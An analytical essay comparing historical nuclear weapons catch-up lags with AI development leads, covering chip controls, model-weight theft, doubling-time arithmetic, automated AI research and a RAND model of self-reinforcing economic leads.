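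Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is more cautious about the comparison. He values the history because all five major powers tried to build the bomb during the war, which makes it something of a natural experiment. But he warns that AI is not itself a weapon, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies and universities may do much of the work on AI. He studies the bomb for hints about dangers and strategies, and doesn't try to derive a timetable from it.

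### Where the causes match and where they don't

Computing power resembles fissile material fairly closely. Both are physical, expensive and slow to obtain, and a government can try to control them at the source. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a longer version of Hendrycks and Schmidt's article, recommends that the American government treat AI chips more like uranium by keeping close records of where they go, building in limits on what they can do, and shutting down smuggling routes.

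Chips may even be easier to control than uranium was. Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium ore but failed because many countries had some. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and Ferguson notes that China lacks the Dutch machines it would need to make such chips cheaply at scale.

But a developer with half its rival's computing power can still train a model, though a weaker or later one, whereas a state needs all the plutonium for a bomb before it can build one. Better software also reduces the computing power a follower needs. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), cites an estimate that software improvements have recently been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. If this continued, matching a given model would take a sixteenth as much computing power two years later. The closest nuclear parallel is the centrifuge, which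 made enrichment much more efficient, but it was a single improvement and came after the first bombs. Chip controls could therefore delay a follower's newest models without keeping it from any particular level of capability for long.

Stolen model weights would help a follower much more than a stolen bomb design did. The American design probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but Soviet workers still had to produce the plutonium. Stolen weights are a finished model that is easy to copy, so the thief skips the research and training, which take up nearly all of the development time, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

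Theft of this kind could almost eliminate a lag overnight, but the thief might not stay level for long. The leader would train a better model, and the thief would have to steal that too or develop its own. Unlike a stolen bomb, which could never have helped to build the next one, a stolen model that was good at AI research could help the thief develop its own successor.

Bostrom argued that even a project that could see its rival's code might need months to change its approach. Larks, another reader in KatjaGrace's discussion, asked why the project couldn't just run the code. DanielFilan answered that the project might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. Both obstacles seem smaller if the project steals a trained model's weights, since a test would quickly show how good the model was.

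Stolen research ideas are closer to what Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave Moscow. Their most valuable secret, that a plutonium bomb needed implosion, was short and easy to pass on. If American companies are ahead because of a few ideas like that, a spy could convey them in a page or two. If they are ahead mainly because they have more chips, there is less worth stealing. Researchers' judgement about which experiments to try is tacit knowledge, which a spy would find hard to copy.

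The Smyth Report was a single publication with deliberate gaps, whereas AI papers appear constantly, often with code or a finished model. An earlier episode in nuclear physics may be a better guide to how followers use AI papers. Ord recounts that only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, thought of a neutron chain reaction in the years before anyone understood fission. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realized, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction was possible.

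One published result had made the next step obvious, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 seems to have done the same for reasoning models. But good scientists can overlook simple ideas. According to Ord, the American project spent two years missing a basic point about how a uranium bomb would have to work, until British scientists explained it.

The weakest comparison is between state bomb projects and private companies. France and India spent many years without deciding to build a bomb, and those years account for much of their catch-up lags. The American programme, which led, also moved slowly before it had firm political support. According to Ord's figures, it spent about $15 million in the three years before it had that support and $1.8 billion in the three years after. The leading Chinese AI developers have already committed themselves, so indecision can hardly add years to their lag.

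AI companies also have to sell their products. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to Katja Grace's guide, argues that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it because it is worth more when more people use it. Selling access also exposes a company to distillation, which the Manhattan Project did not face. If governments took over the leading AI projects, as Bostrom thought they might, the companies would probably sell and publish less, and the lags could lengthen.

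### A target that keeps moving

To have a bomb in 1949, the Soviet Union only had to repeat what the United States had done in 1945, not match later improvements to American bombs. But an AI developer that reproduces a leader's model from seven months ago has a model that the leader has already replaced.

How much this matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose capability doubles every D months for both developers, and the follower is L months behind. The leader's capability is then

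2^(L/D)

times the follower's. The table gives this ratio for lags of four and seven months.

| Doubling time D (months) | Ratio for a 4-month lag | Ratio for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 128 |

A four-month lag can be almost harmless or leave the follower far behind, depending on how fast the technology improves. If capability doubles every month, a four-month lag makes the leader 16 times as capable as the follower, the same ratio as a four-year lag with yearly doubling. We therefore can't infer much about an AI lead from a nuclear lead of the same length unless the two technologies improve at similar speeds.

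The formula assumes that capability is a quantity that can double, and that it doubles at a constant rate. The six-month figure that Sytsma cites measures how much computing power better software saves. A developer with sixteen times as much effective computing power does not necessarily have a model that is sixteen times as useful, let alone sixteen times as much military power. Scores on a benchmark index don't fit the formula, because a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80.

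Some AI capabilities are also fixed targets. A model that can break into a particular bank's computers is dangerous whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. Anthropic's estimate of six to eighteen months for Mythos is a lag of this kind, so the time taken to build a first bomb is a good comparison. The moving target matters more when two sides use their models against each other, for example to attack and defend the same networks.

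A follower might not need to match the leader to deter it. The Soviet Union did not need as many bombs as the United States to retaliate severely against an American attack. Nobody knows whether there is a similar level of AI capability at which a weaker side can deter a stronger one.

Ferguson quotes Anthropic's view that American policy should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubled every six months, that lead would give the United States a 4- to 16-fold advantage. If it doubled every month, even a 12-month lead would give a more than 4,000-fold advantage, though it is hard to believe that capability would keep doubling every month for a year.

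### Whether AI-run research would make a lead permanent

Some people expect doubling times to become very short once AI systems do AI research, because each generation of the leader's models would design a better one. Bostrom argues, in KatjaGrace's summary, that a project that begins this process slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.

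Suppose a developer's models double in capability every six months until they can take over the research, and every month after that. A follower is on the same path, four months behind. When the leader's models can take over the research, they are only 1.6 times as capable as the follower's. Four months later, the follower's models reach that point, but by then the leader's have doubled in capability four times and are 16 times as capable.

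From then on the follower also doubles every month, so the ratio stays at 16. If both later slowed to one doubling a year, the ratio would fall back to 1.3, even though the follower would have been four months behind throughout.

If followers get the same research speed-up as the leader, the lead stops growing, and if returns diminish, it shrinks again. For the lead to keep growing, research would have to keep accelerating, or the follower would have to progress more slowly, perhaps because it had fewer chips. The leader might also use the months when its advantage is greatest to stop the follower from catching up. A slower follower and a leader that blocks its rival both seem more plausible than endless acceleration.

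In a model for RAND, Sytsma examines when a temporary AI lead becomes self-reinforcing. The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs in AI quality, use of AI and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, developers learn more from that use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But imitation tends to close the gaps. The model starts with a lead lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and runs for twenty years.

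The most important number, λ, describes whether a gap in AI quality closes by itself or feeds its own growth. Since nobody knows it, Sytsma draws it at random from a range of −0.3 to 0.5. The upper end comes from the formula

λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

where 1.4 is the yearly growth rate that corresponds to six-month doubling. If only the leader has automated its research, its software improves m times as fast as before, and Sytsma sets m at 4. He assumes that half of software progress matters for overall quality (s = 0.5) and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after imitation (θ = 0.25). This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

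Expecting followers to share the speed-up amounts to assuming that θ is close to zero. The formula then gives almost no self-reinforcement, however fast the research becomes. Sytsma's value of a quarter is a simplifying assumption, not a measurement.

The two blocs moved back towards equality in only 20 to 24 percent of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 percent, depending mainly on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment responded. λ was positive in about 96 percent of the runs that reached this gap, which took about ten years on average to develop.

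These shares depend on Sytsma's range for λ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma gives every value in the range an equal chance, so 62.5 percent of the runs have a positive λ, and the model's rules make all of those diverge. A little over half of the remaining runs converged. A range with a lower upper limit would have produced many more cases of catching up.

A longer initial lead made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. This suggests that the feedback matters more than the length of the lead, which would make the nuclear lags a poor guide to whether an AI lead lasts. However, the result is partly built in because the model is linear, so a gap that tends to close will close whatever its size.

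The model also keeps λ constant for twenty years, so it doesn't allow for diminishing returns to automated research. Research could slow down if good ideas became harder to find or experiments had to wait for equipment. Ferguson lists training data, chip factories and electricity among the constraints on AI. By Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. The longer times are similar to those of whole bomb projects. If hardware became the main obstacle, followers might take years to catch up, as they did when they had to build reactors and enrichment plants.

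Christiano doubts that one group could outpace the rest of the world at all. He calculated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so. The leading companies have since become much larger. Ferguson assumes that four American companies will invest at least $4 trillion over five years, or about $200 billion each a year. By Christiano's reckoning, a company with that budget would need only a fiftyfold increase, which is still large but much less reassuring than his original figure.

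Rivals might also act to keep a lead from becoming permanent. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect that if one government saw another on the verge of superintelligence, it would threaten the other's data centres with cyberattacks. They think the fear of such attacks could keep everyone from trying for a monopoly, and call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Ferguson suggests that China might instead take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it most of the supply of advanced chips.

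The nuclear record has few examples of followers obstructing the leader. Nobody attacked the Manhattan Project's plants, which were secret and out of reach of enemy bombers, and most later attacks and export controls targeted countries trying to catch up. AI data centres are easier to find and, through computer networks, easier to reach. But a company can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, so damage to one site might delay it only until it found other chips.

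Obstruction is much less effective once a lead reinforces itself. Sytsma tested a strong campaign by the follower against the leader's technology and hardware, begun after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The campaign prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases where AI quality did not feed its own growth, but in only 12 percent of those where it did. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. A government that believed these results would want to act early, when it would be hardest to tell whether the leader was about to pull away. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and a rival watching an AI company that kept its best models to itself could similarly misjudge its progress in either direction.
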